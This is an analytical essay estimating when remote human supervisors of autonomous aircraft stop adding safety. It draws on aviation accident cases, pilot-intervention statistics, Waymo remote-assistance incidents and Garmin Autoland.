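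Rejected take-offs add more. They led to about one overrun per three million take-offs, and about 55% of the aircraft that overran would probably have been safe if the crew had continued. That is roughly 0.18 avoidable overruns per million flights. Together, the two errors give an h of about 0.2 per million flights, a fifth of the value in the invented fleet. The break-even point would then be about 0.4 accidents per million flights if the supervisor rescued half of the failing flights, or about 2 if the supervisor rescued a tenth.

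This estimate is too low in that it leaves out engine mishandling and every other kind of error, but it also counts some overruns that did little damage, which pushes it up. It assumes that supervisors would intervene about as often as pilots do, which may well be wrong. Pilots in these records were mostly reacting to an alarm, a bang or a visible fault, whereas a supervisor might also intervene because a safe manoeuvre looks odd on a screen.

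A remote supervisor who isn't in danger may be less likely to grab the wrong control in a panic, but may also have no second pilot to question the decision. If the data link delays a stop command by two seconds, an aircraft moving at 140 knots covers about 140 metres of runway before the command arrives, so a command sent just in time could arrive too late.

Slow and weak responses would still matter on flights that the autonomy can't handle, because they reduce r. TCAS warns pilots of danger and shows them which way to go, and they are already at the controls. Even so, by the more lenient method, they responded adequately within eight seconds only about 55% of the time. When the autonomy misses a problem, a supervisor gets no such instruction and has to detect the danger before deciding what to do.

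## How often do pilots save flights that automation would have lost?

Accident records help estimate h but are a poor guide to r, because when a crew copes with a failed pump and lands on time, the only record may be a line in the maintenance log.

Aviation safety investigators study the aircraft that crashed and rarely the ones that landed safely. NASA's Jon Holbrook has built his case for pilots on this gap. *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, 2019) compares it with a problem from the Second World War, when Allied planners wanted to add armour where returning aircraft had the most bullet holes. The statistician Abraham Wald pointed out that aircraft hit in other places hadn't come back, so the armour belonged where the survivors had no holes. The planners had the opposite problem to today's investigators, because they were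 looking only at the aircraft that returned.

Holbrook and colleagues were responding to arguments that count the accidents pilots cause but not the ones they prevent. In 2016, for example, Uber noted that pilot error is a leading cause of fatal crashes and concluded that the quickest route to full autonomy would also be the quickest route to the safest air taxis. That conclusion follows only if pilots cause more accidents than they prevent.

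### Where the figure of 157,000 comes from

Holbrook (2019), in *Exploring Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, tries to put a number on the missing successes, in what he calls a thought experiment. From 2007 to 2016, the world's airline jets made 244 million departures and had 388 accidents, or one accident per 629,000 flights. If human error figures in 80% of accidents, it figured in about 310 of these. If pilots manage a malfunction on 20% of flights, they did so on about 48.8 million. Dividing one by the other gives

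48.8 million / 310 ≈ 157,000

malfunctions managed for every accident involving human error. The 80% is the top of a range that starts at 70%, but using 70% would only raise the result to about 180,000.

In the slides, Holbrook concludes from this only that looking at errors alone leaves out most of what people do. Later versions make stronger claims. NASA's *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), an article in a pilots' union magazine, describes the 157,000 as times when pilots "intervened to keep flights safe". In Aviation Week's *A New Approach To Resilient Performance In Aviation Safety*, Holbrook says that pilot intervention has "kept millions of flights safe". Those statements are true only if a large share of the malfunctions would have endangered the flight without the pilot.

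### What does the 20% count?

The 20% figure comes from a 2013 report by a joint working group of the FAA and the aviation industry. It used data from audits in which trained observers watch crews on ordinary flights. *Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures* (Chandra, Sparko and Kendra, 2023), a study by the US government's Volpe Center, describes the figure as the share of flights on which a malfunction was "a threat to flight path management", which means keeping the aircraft on its intended course, height and speed. Holbrook and colleagues describe the same 20% as malfunctions "requiring flight crew intervention", which sounds more serious.

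In these audits, a threat is anything outside the crew's control that they have to allow for. An autopilot that disconnects unexpectedly in smooth air and a double engine failure could both qualify, and both would count equally toward the 20%.

The working group also found that malfunctions were a factor in 15% of the 26 accidents it studied. Malfunctions were therefore apparently no more common on flights that crashed than on ordinary ones, although 15% is only about four accidents, and being a "factor" in an accident is a stricter test than being a "threat". The figures could mean that most malfunctions are harmless or that crews deal with nearly all of the dangerous ones.

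The ratio depends almost entirely on which is right:

| Share of the 48.8 million interventions that were rescues | Rescues in ten years | Rescues per human-error accident | Extra accidents per million flights without those rescues |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 48.8 million | 157,000 | 200,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 4.9 million | 15,700 | 20,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 48,800 | 157 | 200 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 488 | 1.6 | 2 |

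Nobody has measured what share of pilots' interventions save a flight that would otherwise have crashed. If all of them did, one flight in five would have crashed without the pilot. If one in 10 did, one flight in 50 would have been heading for an accident, which is hard to believe of aircraft with backups for most of their important systems. One in 1,000 is easier to believe, and would still make pilots enormously valuable. At one in 100,000, rescues would only slightly outnumber accidents involving human error, and at one in 157,000 the two would be equal.

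### Jobs that pilots have because nobody automated them

Today's airliners rely on pilots to lower the landing gear, so nearly every flight would crash if the cockpit were empty. Pilots prevent that accident every time they land, but this isn't evidence that software would fail to lower it. Pilots also handle many malfunctions because designers left the task to them. For example, a pilot switches to a backup pump by hand, but the designers of an autonomous aircraft would have to automate the switch.

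Chandra and colleagues give some idea of what managing a malfunction involves. They searched a NASA database of incidents that pilots report voluntarily, found 456 reports, and dropped the very short ones. They read the rest in random order until they had 20 in which a malfunction affected, or could have affected, the crew's control of the aircraft.

Most of these crews found the right checklist and followed it. They could rarely fix the fault in the air, so they usually diverted, turned back or continued to their destination. In one typical case, a crew noticed strong engine vibration during the climb, shut down the engine as the handbook directed, and landed elsewhere. Software could do much of this, because a checklist is close to a program.

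In a few cases, the checklists didn't cover the problem. One crew switched on the anti-icing system and immediately lost several instruments and flight-control functions. The handbook didn't explain the combination, so they flew by hand and diverted. In about half of the reports, the crew had trouble working out what was wrong, often because the instruments contradicted each other or the fault came and went. Software might do worse than pilots in such cases, but 20 reports chosen for their seriousness can't show how common they are.

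The 310 accidents in the other half of Holbrook's ratio also overstate the number that interventions caused. They include mistakes in jobs that software would do on an autonomous aircraft, such as judging a landing. They also include failures to save an aircraft that was already in trouble, which don't reduce net safety. Both halves of the ratio are therefore too large, and the first is far larger than the number of rescues. The ratio is a good reply to the claim that the 80% figure proves pilots make flying more dangerous, but it can't be used to estimate r or h.

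### Fourteen accidents that could have been worse

Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj (2023) looked for rescues in emergencies that ended better than expected. Their University of Michigan study for the FAA, *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation*, covers 14 airline accidents between 1988 and 2018, chosen mostly from an FAA database of lessons learned and a pilots' union's awards for airmanship. They read the official reports, interviews and other accounts, and classified what each crew had done beyond routine flying and following checklists.

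Sarter and colleagues found that crews contributed in two main ways. Some adapted a procedure that didn't quite fit, such as landing with the flaps less extended than the checklist required because the damaged aircraft was hard to control. Others invented a solution on the spot. They list at least one such improvisation in 12 of the 14 accidents.

The most impressive example is United Airlines Flight 232 in 1989. The tail engine of a DC-10 burst and disabled all three hydraulic systems, so the pilots could not move the control surfaces. The manufacturer, the airline and the FAA had considered this so unlikely that no procedure existed for it. The crew steered by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines, helped by an instructor who was travelling as a passenger and had practised the technique in a simulator. The aircraft broke up on landing at Sioux City, but 185 of the 296 people on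 board survived.

An ordinary autopilot could not have saved the flight, because it also worked through the hydraulics. This makes it one of the clearest cases of pilots saving a flight that automation would have lost. But in 1995, NASA landed an MD-11, a successor to the DC-10, with a computer steering by engine thrust alone. Once people have shown that a rescue is possible, engineers can sometimes build it into the software, which reduces the need for human intervention in later aircraft.

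Other cases on the list are weaker evidence. When an engine on United Airlines Flight 1175 partly came apart in 2018, the crew shut it down and landed on the other one, as airline pilots train to do. Sarter and colleagues credit the crew with improvising when they had the engine photographed from the cabin and worked out from vibrations that debris had hit the tail. Both steps were sensible, but the aircraft might well have landed safely without them.

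The study also left out the crews' mistakes, because its purpose was to find what went right. Two fuel leaks show why that omission matters. In 2010, an engine on Qantas Flight 32 exploded and punctured the left wing. The on-screen procedure called for moving fuel from the good wing into the leaking one, but the crew had seen the leak from the cabin and refused. In 2001, the crew of Air Transat Flight 236 didn't realise that a leak was causing their fuel imbalance. They moved fuel towards the leaking side and lost it. Both engines later stopped over the Atlantic, and the pilots glided for 19 minutes to a runway in the Azores. The glide took great skill, but the crew's own intervention had made the emergency worse.

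A list of successes can't give a rate either, because it leaves out the crews who failed. Six of the 14 accidents on the list happened in the ten years that Holbrook's calculation covers. There must have been many more than six rescues in that time and far fewer than 48.8 million, but the higher figure is about eight million times the lower one.

### Qantas 72: a computer orders a dive

On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet on its way from Singapore to Perth. One of its three air data units began sending occasional false spikes in the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The flight-control software was supposed to ignore a spike by using a stored value for 1.2 seconds. The designers hadn't allowed for a second spike arriving just as that period ended, so the false value got through and the computers pushed the nose down.

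The autopilot had disconnected about two minutes earlier, and the captain was flying by hand. The aircraft dropped 650 feet in the first dive, and the pilots returned it to its cruising height within 20 seconds. A few minutes later it dived 400 feet, and they recovered again. The dives threw people against the ceiling and seriously injured 12 of them.

The captain never worked out the cause, but he noticed that his own display was unreliable and used the first officer's display and the standby instruments instead. He ignored a stream of false warnings, flew by hand the rest of the way, and descended in wide, cautious turns in case the aircraft dived again. It landed safely at Learmonth in Western Australia.

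This incident is a strong case for having a person who can distrust the computer. The software failed in a way its designers hadn't foreseen, and the captain found a safe way to fly without understanding the fault. It is less clear that he saved the aircraft. The false data came in brief spikes and the aircraft was seven miles up, so software designed to fly without a pilot might have levelled off by itself. But the A330's autopilot had already disconnected, which it could do only because there was a pilot to take over.

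The captain also couldn't prevent the injuries, because the first dive came without warning. Someone watching from the ground would have been no faster.

### Three crews and one fault on the 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the nose down if the angle of attack seemed too high. It relied on one sensor at a time and activated only when a pilot was flying by hand. On three flights in late 2018 and early 2019, the sensor was faulty at takeoff or failed moments later, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

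On 28 October 2018, the captain of Lion Air Flight 43 compared the displays, saw that his own disagreed with the first officer's, and chose to keep flying manually. The crew eventually switched off the electric motor that MCAS, an automated system, was using to move the tail, and flew on to Jakarta. They had never heard of MCAS, but an off-duty pilot in the cockpit helped them.

The next morning, another crew took off in the same aircraft, operating as Lion Air Flight 610. For several minutes the captain held the nose up by repeatedly trimming against the software, while the first officer struggled to find the right checklist. The captain then handed over control without explaining what he had been doing, and the first officer couldn't keep the nose up. The aircraft crashed into the sea about 11 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

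By the time Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 took off on 10 March 2019, Boeing and the FAA had told airlines how to respond if MCAS wrongly pushed the nose down. The crew switched off the electric trim, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the trim wheel by hand. They apparently switched the electric trim back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died. American and Ethiopian investigators disagreed about how clear the instructions had been.

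One of the three crews saved its aircraft. If we treat the flights as a random sample, that result is compatible with any r from about 1% to 91%, so it is almost useless for estimating r. It is much better evidence that r varies between crews. The two Lion Air crews flew the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor less than a day apart, and neither knew about the software, but only one of them saved the aircraft.

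Chandra and colleagues suggest that pilots' experience made much of the difference in the five accidents they studied, which include the two MAX crashes and Qantas 72, but they acknowledge that its effect is hard to separate from other factors. The Qantas crew met their fault in calm cruise, while the MAX crews were busy just after take-off. A third pilot may also have mattered. In half of the accidents that Sarter and colleagues studied, extra pilots helped handle the emergency.

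Pilots also vary in a simulator, where everyone faces the same situation. Chandra and colleagues describe a 1997 experiment by Beringer and Harris in which 25 private pilots faced an autopilot fault that kept trimming the nose up. The pilots took about 10 seconds on average to respond. They then took another 35 seconds on average, with a range of 5 to 110, to pull the circuit breaker that stopped the fault. Only three pilots chose the best response.

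An average r can therefore hide supervisors who do harm. Suppose the autonomy in the invented fleet would have five accidents per million flights on its own. Half of the supervisors have an r of 0.9 and the other half 0.1, and each group causes one accident per million flights it supervises. Per million flights, the better half prevent 4.5 accidents and the weaker half prevent 0.5. Supervision improves safety overall, but the weaker half cause more accidents than they prevent, so their flights would be safer without them.

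The MAX flights also support Holbrook's complaint about missing records. The Lion Air 43 crew reported some faults after landing, but didn't record in the aircraft's log that the stall warning had been continuous or that they had switched off the trim. Neither the mechanics nor the next crew learned how serious the problem had been. If the aircraft hadn't crashed the next day, few people would have heard of the rescue.

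But the pilots saved the flight from a hazard that existed partly because there were pilots. Boeing had let MCAS rely on one sensor, assuming that a pilot would quickly recognise and counter a malfunction. A designer who expected nobody to step in would have had to make the software safer. Boeing later did so by making MCAS compare two sensors and limiting how often it could act.

### Why the numbers don't carry over to a supervisor on the ground

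Pilots on board can inspect and feel the aircraft directly, while a remote supervisor has only what the sensors and cameras send. The second officer on Qantas Flight 32 walked into the cabin to look at the wing. On Aloha Airlines Flight 243, which lost part of its roof in 1988, the captain felt the aircraft become "springy" at some settings and chose a landing speed and flap position accordingly.

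The pilots were also in practice. They flew for a living and had flown the aircraft minutes earlier, and several of those who coped best had decades of experience. A supervisor may have the right licence but little recent experience of handling an aircraft.

These pilots also had full controls. The Qantas 72 captain could push and pull against the computer's commands, and the United 232 crew could set each engine separately. Holbrook and Null warn in *The Unintended Consequences of Focusing on Human Error* (2023) that a design meant to protect a system from people's mistakes can also prevent them from stepping in. Many remote supervisors will be able to choose a new route or order a landing, but not move the control surfaces. Giving them those controls wouldn't necessarily help, because a delay on the data link could make flying by hand through a sudden dive dangerous.

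Deciding where to land was a large part of what the crews in the Volpe reports did. A remote supervisor could do it nearly as well, because it doesn't require being in the cockpit or handling the controls. It is also one of the easier parts of the crews' job to automate.

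## Can a remote supervisor handle new situations better than the aircraft?

The main hope for remote supervisors is that people cope better than software with situations nobody planned for. This is probably true of some problems that develop slowly, especially when the supervisor can find out something the aircraft can't detect. It is much less likely when there are only seconds to act, when the software fails without a sign of trouble, or when one event affects many aircraft at once.

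According to the argument from novelty, engineers design and test the autonomy for conditions they can foresee. If one of those conditions causes failures, they can usually reproduce and fix the problem, so a growing share of the remaining failures comes from situations nobody foresaw. People can reason about such situations from general knowledge, which flight software lacks. As the software improves, the supervisor should therefore rescue a larger share of the flights on which the autonomy still fails, so r should rise.

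Suppose early software would have 100 accidents per million flights if left alone, 90 of them from foreseen causes. Engineers later eliminate 89 of those 90, along with half of the other 10. The supervisor rescues half of the flights with foreseen failures, so the overall r depends on how well they handle the unforeseen ones:

| Share of unforeseen failures rescued | r with early software | r with improved software |
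|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| 10% | 0.46 | 0.17 |

After the improvement, the supervisor in the first row still prevents 4.5 accidents per million flights, while the one in the second row prevents one. If each also causes one accident per million flights, as in the invented fleet, the second supervisor adds no net safety. So if the argument is right about which failures remain, r depends almost entirely on a number that nobody has measured.

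The number may be low, because if engineers didn't foresee a situation, they didn't design a display for it and instructors didn't teach it. The pilots of United 232 could feel how their crippled aircraft responded to the throttles, but a remote supervisor gets only the readings and pictures that the system was designed to send.

Software can also handle some situations its designers didn't foresee. Software that keeps clear of any solid object will avoid a drifting advertising balloon even if nobody tested it with one. Operators can make new situations rarer by restricting where the aircraft fly. The Air Current makes a similar point about the Kobe Bryant crash, noting that nobody would let an autonomous aircraft fly into cloud at random.

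### What a remote rescue requires

To rescue a flight from the ground, a supervisor has to notice that something is wrong, understand it, decide what to do and get a command to the aircraft. The times here are rough estimates:

| Step | Time | Information | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Seconds with an alarm, minutes or never without one | A reading, picture or radio call that differs from normal | A way to bring up the right aircraft's display |
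| Understand | Seconds for a familiar fault, minutes for a strange one | Raw sensor readings, and what the autonomy is trying to do | A way to query the aircraft or move a camera |
| Decide | Seconds to minutes | Remaining fuel or battery, weather, traffic and open landing sites | A way to check that the aircraft can fly the new plan |
| Act | Usually under a second on the link, plus the time to enter the command and for the aircraft to respond | Confirmation that the aircraft has received the command | A command that fits the problem |

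If the supervisor takes 10 seconds to notice a problem, 30 to understand it, 15 to decide what to do and 5 to send a command, the response takes a minute. An air taxi flying at 120 mph covers two miles in that time. A strange fault may take even longer. The private pilots who faced a runaway trim fault in a simulator were already at the controls, and they still took about 45 seconds on average to stop it.

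The data link usually accounts for little of the delay. In 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven driverless-vehicle companies about their links to remote staff. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, his office's report, gives average one-way delays of about 100 to 300 milliseconds, and the longest worst case that any company gave was 500. Because the picture and the command are both delayed, even that worst case would add only about a second to the minute. An extra second matters a great deal to someone steering by hand, but hardly at all to someone choosing an airport. Satellite links to aircraft may be slower.

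### Seconds or minutes?

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi was travelling at 17 mph near a school in Santa Monica, California, when a nine-year-old ran into the road between two stopped cars. The taxi braked but hit the child, who reported minor injuries. A remote agent in Michigan then called 911 and later directed the taxi to the kerb. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, gives this preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

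The remote agent helped after the collision but could not have prevented it. Signals between Waymo's cars and its agents in the United States take an average of 150 milliseconds each way. At 17 mph, the taxi would have travelled more than two metres between sending a picture and receiving a command, even if the agent had reacted instantly.

Aviation has its own emergencies of this kind, such as the first dive on Qantas 72, a drone motor failing just above the ground, or another aircraft appearing out of cloud. The aircraft has to handle these itself, however strange the cause. Engineers are working on automatic collision avoidance. NASA describes a dozen test flights in which two Sikorsky helicopters, guided by the agency's software, flew autonomously over Long Island Sound and avoided simulated traffic.

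Other problems develop over minutes. A storm may take 20 minutes to reach an airport. If a landing site is closed, a supervisor can phone to ask whether it will reopen before the aircraft arrives. If two controllers give conflicting instructions, the supervisor can ask which one applies, while software with no rule for the conflict may follow the wrong one. The supervisor can help with these problems without being cleverer than the software, because a phone call can supply information the software lacks.

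A supervisor can help only between the first sign they could notice and the last moment at which a command would work, so even a slow problem can leave very little time. For example, a battery cell may deteriorate for an hour, but the voltage on the supervisor's screen may start to fall only 30 seconds before the drone loses power.

Slow problems also give the autonomy the most time to find a solution. Engineers can write rules for familiar ones, such as storms and closed airports, and will probably do so early. The supervisor would then mainly handle slow problems that are unusual, such as an airport that is officially open but has a crowd on the runway.

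### One supervisor and three aircraft

Supervisors will have less time for each problem if they watch several aircraft. Wisk is developing a four-passenger air taxi with no cockpit and wants one person on the ground to supervise three at a time. AIN's *Wisk Tests 1:3 Supervisor Ratio for Autonomous eVTOL Aircraft Flight* (2026) reports that the company considers this ratio essential to making the service affordable.

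In July 2026, Wisk announced that it had tested the ratio in a simulation with NASA. According to Wisk (2026), its supervisors managed simulated flights between two airfields in the San Francisco Bay Area while talking to air traffic controllers, who used their existing tools and procedures. Wisk and NASA jointly designed the scenarios, which included routine flights and emergencies. They measured how quickly people responded to calls and completed tasks, how well they understood the situation, and how hard they felt they were working.

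Brinkmann, who covered the trial for Aerospace America, reports that it lasted four days. In some scenarios, an aircraft had to break off its landing and go to another airport, and sometimes one supervisor had to handle more than one emergency at once. Wisk said the trial showed that one person can safely manage three aircraft.

That conclusion is hard to check. Wisk's announcement omits the scores and the number of supervisors who took part, and the company declined to tell Brinkmann how many flights it had simulated. The trial is some evidence that the workload is manageable, but it can't be used to estimate r, because landing three aircraft safely counts as a rescue only if the autonomy would have crashed one of them. Wisk and NASA also wrote the emergencies in advance, so the trial could not include any that nobody had foreseen.

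Earlier work at NASA's Langley Research Center, described by Aerospace America, was less encouraging. Operators in simulations said they could deal with only one problem at a time and would have to leave routine work to the automation. When shown static mock-ups of a screen for ten aircraft, the operators said there was too much to take in. The researchers think going from four aircraft to ten would fundamentally change the task.

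People's reactions to mock-ups are weak evidence for a limit of four, though a consultant who saw the results took them as the first practical indication of one. Michael Politowicz, one of the researchers, told the magazine that the right number depends on what the operator has to do. Sadler and Brandt, in slides on NASA research into remote piloting, also say it depends largely on workload and how much the automation helps, although performance has often been worse with more vehicles.

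A person who can handle only one problem at a time could supervise several very reliable aircraft if the aircraft failed independently, because two would rarely need help at the same time. But a storm or a power cut can affect all of them at once.

### When an automated pilot fails silently

A Georgia Tech experiment shows how people can miss a failure that software doesn't report. In *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*, Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues had 28 people with no pilot training work with an automated pilot in a flight simulator. The participants identified ships along a coast while the software flew. Enemy ships damaged the aircraft if it came within range.

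In the simpler mode, the aircraft followed a fixed search pattern, and the participant had to redirect it around enemy ships. In the other mode, the software avoided the ships by repeatedly calculating the smallest change to the planned course that would keep the aircraft out of every ship's range.

With few ships on the map, the aircraft took hardly any damage in either mode. With many, it took more damage when the participant had to avoid them, while the software usually kept it safe. However, the software's method relied on the ships being far enough apart that it had to avoid only one at a time. Sometimes their ranges overlapped and the calculation had no solution. The aircraft then continued into danger without a warning from the software, and took damage unless the participant redirected it.

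The experiment shows, on a small scale, what the novelty argument predicts. The software eliminated most ordinary failures, and those that remained came from a situation outside its designers' assumptions. Participants could see the danger on a map and could have avoided it by setting a new waypoint, but some didn't. Agbeyibor and colleagues don't report how often participants saved the aircraft, so we can't calculate r from this experiment.

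They do report that participants were less aware of the situation when the software did more. In the busy scenario, 70.3% passed a test question in the simpler mode, compared with 44.4% when the software avoided ships by itself. But the two modes had different questions, and the second mode's may have been harder. The example given for the simpler mode is how many red ships had appeared, and the example for the other is which quarter of the search area was emptiest. Eye tracking also showed that people looked at the control station just as much in both modes.

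The participants were 23 on average, had no professional training for the job, and sat in a simulated cabin. Trained supervisors might notice more, but they would see such failures far less often.

### What remote staff do for driverless taxis

Driverless taxis are the vehicles in daily commercial service that most resemble autonomous aircraft. Waymo's cars contact remote agents when the software has low confidence about how to proceed, and the agents answer questions or suggest a route but don't steer. In Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*, the company says these agents don't passively monitor the cars to spot when to intervene. Waymo has about 70 agents on duty for some 3,000 cars, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). That is one agent for every 43 cars, too few to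 watch them all.

Markey's office asked all seven companies how often remote staff intervene, and every one refused to answer. Without those figures, outsiders can't calculate how often the staff help or do harm, so the public evidence is mostly individual cases.

In one of them, a remote agent gave a car the wrong answer. On 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms extended. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), also a preliminary account, an empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped correctly. It then sent remote assistance a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan replied "No", and the car drove past the bus without injuring anyone.

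If the car would otherwise have waited for the bus to leave, this was an erroneous intervention. The agent also misjudged an ordinary situation that any driver should recognise. Waymo told Markey the following month that its software can reject an agent's suggestion, but in Austin it had followed a wrong one. Markey's office asks whether the agent had a US driving licence. Waymo waives that requirement for its overseas staff, but this agent was in Michigan, so ignorance of American road rules probably isn't the explanation.

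Wrong answers from agents are unlikely to be the whole problem, so the case doesn't show that the cars would do better alone. Austin's school district documented 19 violations involving Waymo cars and school buses, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo issued a software fix, but most of the incidents known to the federal road-safety regulator happened after the company said every car had it. In November 2026 the regulator began reviewing whether the fix was adequate.

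Remote staff who wait for requests can also help only if the software detects that it needs help. Miller (2026), in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, reports that Waymo recalled the cars after several had driven past closed ramps into construction sites. Software that mistakes a closed ramp for an open one would not request help. A supervisor watching the cars might have seen the barriers, which supports having aircraft supervisors monitor flights instead of waiting for requests.

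### When every vehicle needs help at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put many traffic lights out. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo (2026), a filing to California's utilities commission, this process worked well for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests began to far exceed their usual number. The agents fell behind, and some cars waited at junctions for an answer. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

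Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that Waymo classed as needing outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and in the rest, staff or others had to retrieve it. Not all of the stops involved dark traffic lights, and Waymo notes that nobody can be sure the agent's help was necessary without an expert review of each stop.

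The remote agents helped many cars through an unusual situation. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, though it doesn't say how many of those crossings involved an agent. But the cars that waited caused harm. The city's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late after a disabled Waymo car blocked its way. Emergency dispatchers called the company's hotline 31 times, and one staff member spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The city acknowledges that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

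Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That seems right, because Waymo's engineers had foreseen dark traffic lights, but the company wasn't ready for hundreds of cars sending the same request in one evening. Missy Cummings of George Mason University said the outage highlighted the need to regulate how companies use remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

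The same thing could easily happen to aircraft. Suppose one supervisor watches 12 delivery drones, each of which needs a one-minute decision once an hour. The supervisor is normally busy for only 12 minutes an hour. But if a storm closes the drones' base and all 12 need a decision at once, the last one waits 11 minutes before the supervisor looks at it. Unlike a car waiting at a junction, a drone may run out of battery in that time.

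A serious weakness in the novelty argument is that many of the strangest situations, such as blackouts, earthquakes and satellite failures, affect a whole fleet at once. Each aircraft then gets the least attention when it most needs a person. The supervisor may still be able to help by making one decision for all the aircraft, such as sending every drone to the same alternative base. Waymo's staff can now do something similar by marking an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of questions they send.

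That change also shows that developers can build the way people handled a new situation into the software. The next blackout will be a foreseen problem. San Francisco replies that other disasters will follow, and it wants operators to plan for them and test those plans with the city's emergency services.

### What aircraft can already do alone

Garmin Autoland, a system that can land a small aircraft without a pilot's help, had its first emergency use on the day of the blackout. According to The Air Current, a 1999 accident directly inspired the system. A Learjet lost cabin pressure and flew on for hours with an unresponsive crew, then crashed, killing everyone on board, including the golfer Payne Stewart.

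AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) describes the first real case. A twin-propeller King Air with two pilots and no passengers was climbing through 23,000 feet over Colorado when it suddenly lost cabin pressure. The pilots put on oxygen masks. Autoland engaged, chose an airport near Denver, flew there, landed, braked to a stop and shut down the engines.

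Both pilots stayed conscious and could have taken over. The operator says they left the system on because they were in cloud and ice over mountains, didn't know why the pressure had failed, and had to use all of its emergency functions or none. They monitored it for malfunctions, so they were in effect supervisors who chose not to intervene, and this was probably a good decision.

However, the software wrongly reported to controllers that the pilots were incapacitated, and a controller treated the aircraft as having no radio. The mistake did no harm because the controllers cleared the aircraft to land on any runway and held other traffic away. The system's design relies on such help. FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview* explains that the system pauses for 25 seconds after its first distress call so that controllers can move other aircraft.

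Fliegerfaust's *Garmin Autoland system*, an article on an aviation blog, lists traffic, closed runways and new routes from controllers among the system's limits. A supervisor could help most with slow problems like these. If a fuel truck had stalled on the chosen runway that day, somebody would have had to notice and either move it or take over the aircraft.

One landing is also very little evidence about reliability. More than 2,500 aircraft had the system by October 2026, but Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, counted only one recorded real activation. One success in one attempt is compatible with any success rate from about 2.5% to 100%. The pilots might well have landed safely themselves, so the landing doesn't show that the software prevented an accident.

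### Does recent AI progress settle the question?

Autoland follows rules that engineers wrote for a particular emergency. In tests, the best general AI models now come much closer to handling new situations, which, on the novelty argument, only people can do. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI can work out unfamiliar environments for itself. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people could solve every environment when the test launched in March 2026, while the best models scored under 1%. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and about 70% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

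That rise from under 1% to 100% in eight months is strong evidence against the idea that only people can work out an unfamiliar situation. The argument for the supervisor therefore has to depend on what the software in a particular aircraft can do, rather than on a permanent human advantage in reasoning.

That software may do much worse than the best AI model for several reasons. A model in a test can explore and recover from a bad move, but an aircraft may get only one attempt. Large models also normally run in data centres, so an aircraft would have to carry enough computing power to run one or depend on the same data link as the supervisor. A model's performance can also depend heavily on its setup, as the gap between the two November scores shows, and an aircraft's sensors may give the software a poor picture of an unfamiliar situation.

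Aviation also needs far lower failure rates than such a test can measure. A model that solved 1,000 unfamiliar problems without a mistake could still have a true failure rate as high as about 3 in 1,000. That might be good enough for software that acts only when a flight is already in danger, since even a perfect supervisor would struggle to save 99.7% of such flights. That rate would be far too high if the model could also change the course of safe flights, because its mistakes could then endanger them.

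Flight software also changes slowly, because engineers have to test each change and regulators have to approve it. An aircraft may fly for years with software much less adaptable than the best AI model available. A supervisor on the ground could consult that model long before anyone installs it in the aircraft. This might raise r by helping the supervisor understand a strange fault faster, but it could also give them more reasons to interfere with a safe flight.

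## How could anyone show that supervision no longer helps?

Anyone claiming that a fleet would be safer without supervisors has to show that q, the chance of an accident if nobody intervenes, has fallen below the break-even point of roughly h / r. But q, h and r are all hard to measure, because accidents are rare and supervisors change the outcomes of the flights they watch.

### How many accident-free flights would be enough?

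The best possible test result is a long run of flights with no accidents. The chance that n flights all end safely is (1 − q)^n, which is very nearly e^(−qn). Statisticians usually set the upper limit on q at the value that would make such a run only 5% likely. Because e^(−3) is about 0.05,

95% upper limit on q ≈ 3 / n

The invented fleet's break-even point was two accidents per million flights, so an operator would need about 1.5 million accident-free flights without human intervention to show that q is below that. If one aircraft crashed during the test, the operator would need about 2.4 million flights.

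Many fleets that should pass would fail. If q were one in a million, half the break-even point, the chance of 1.5 million flights without an accident would be only 22%. If q were 0.1 in a million, the chance would be 86%.

A large drone company could at least attempt the test. Zipline (2026), an American operator, reports 3,000 deliveries a day. At that rate, 1.5 million flights would take 500 days. A cargo company with 20 planes that each fly four times a day would need 51 years to complete as many.

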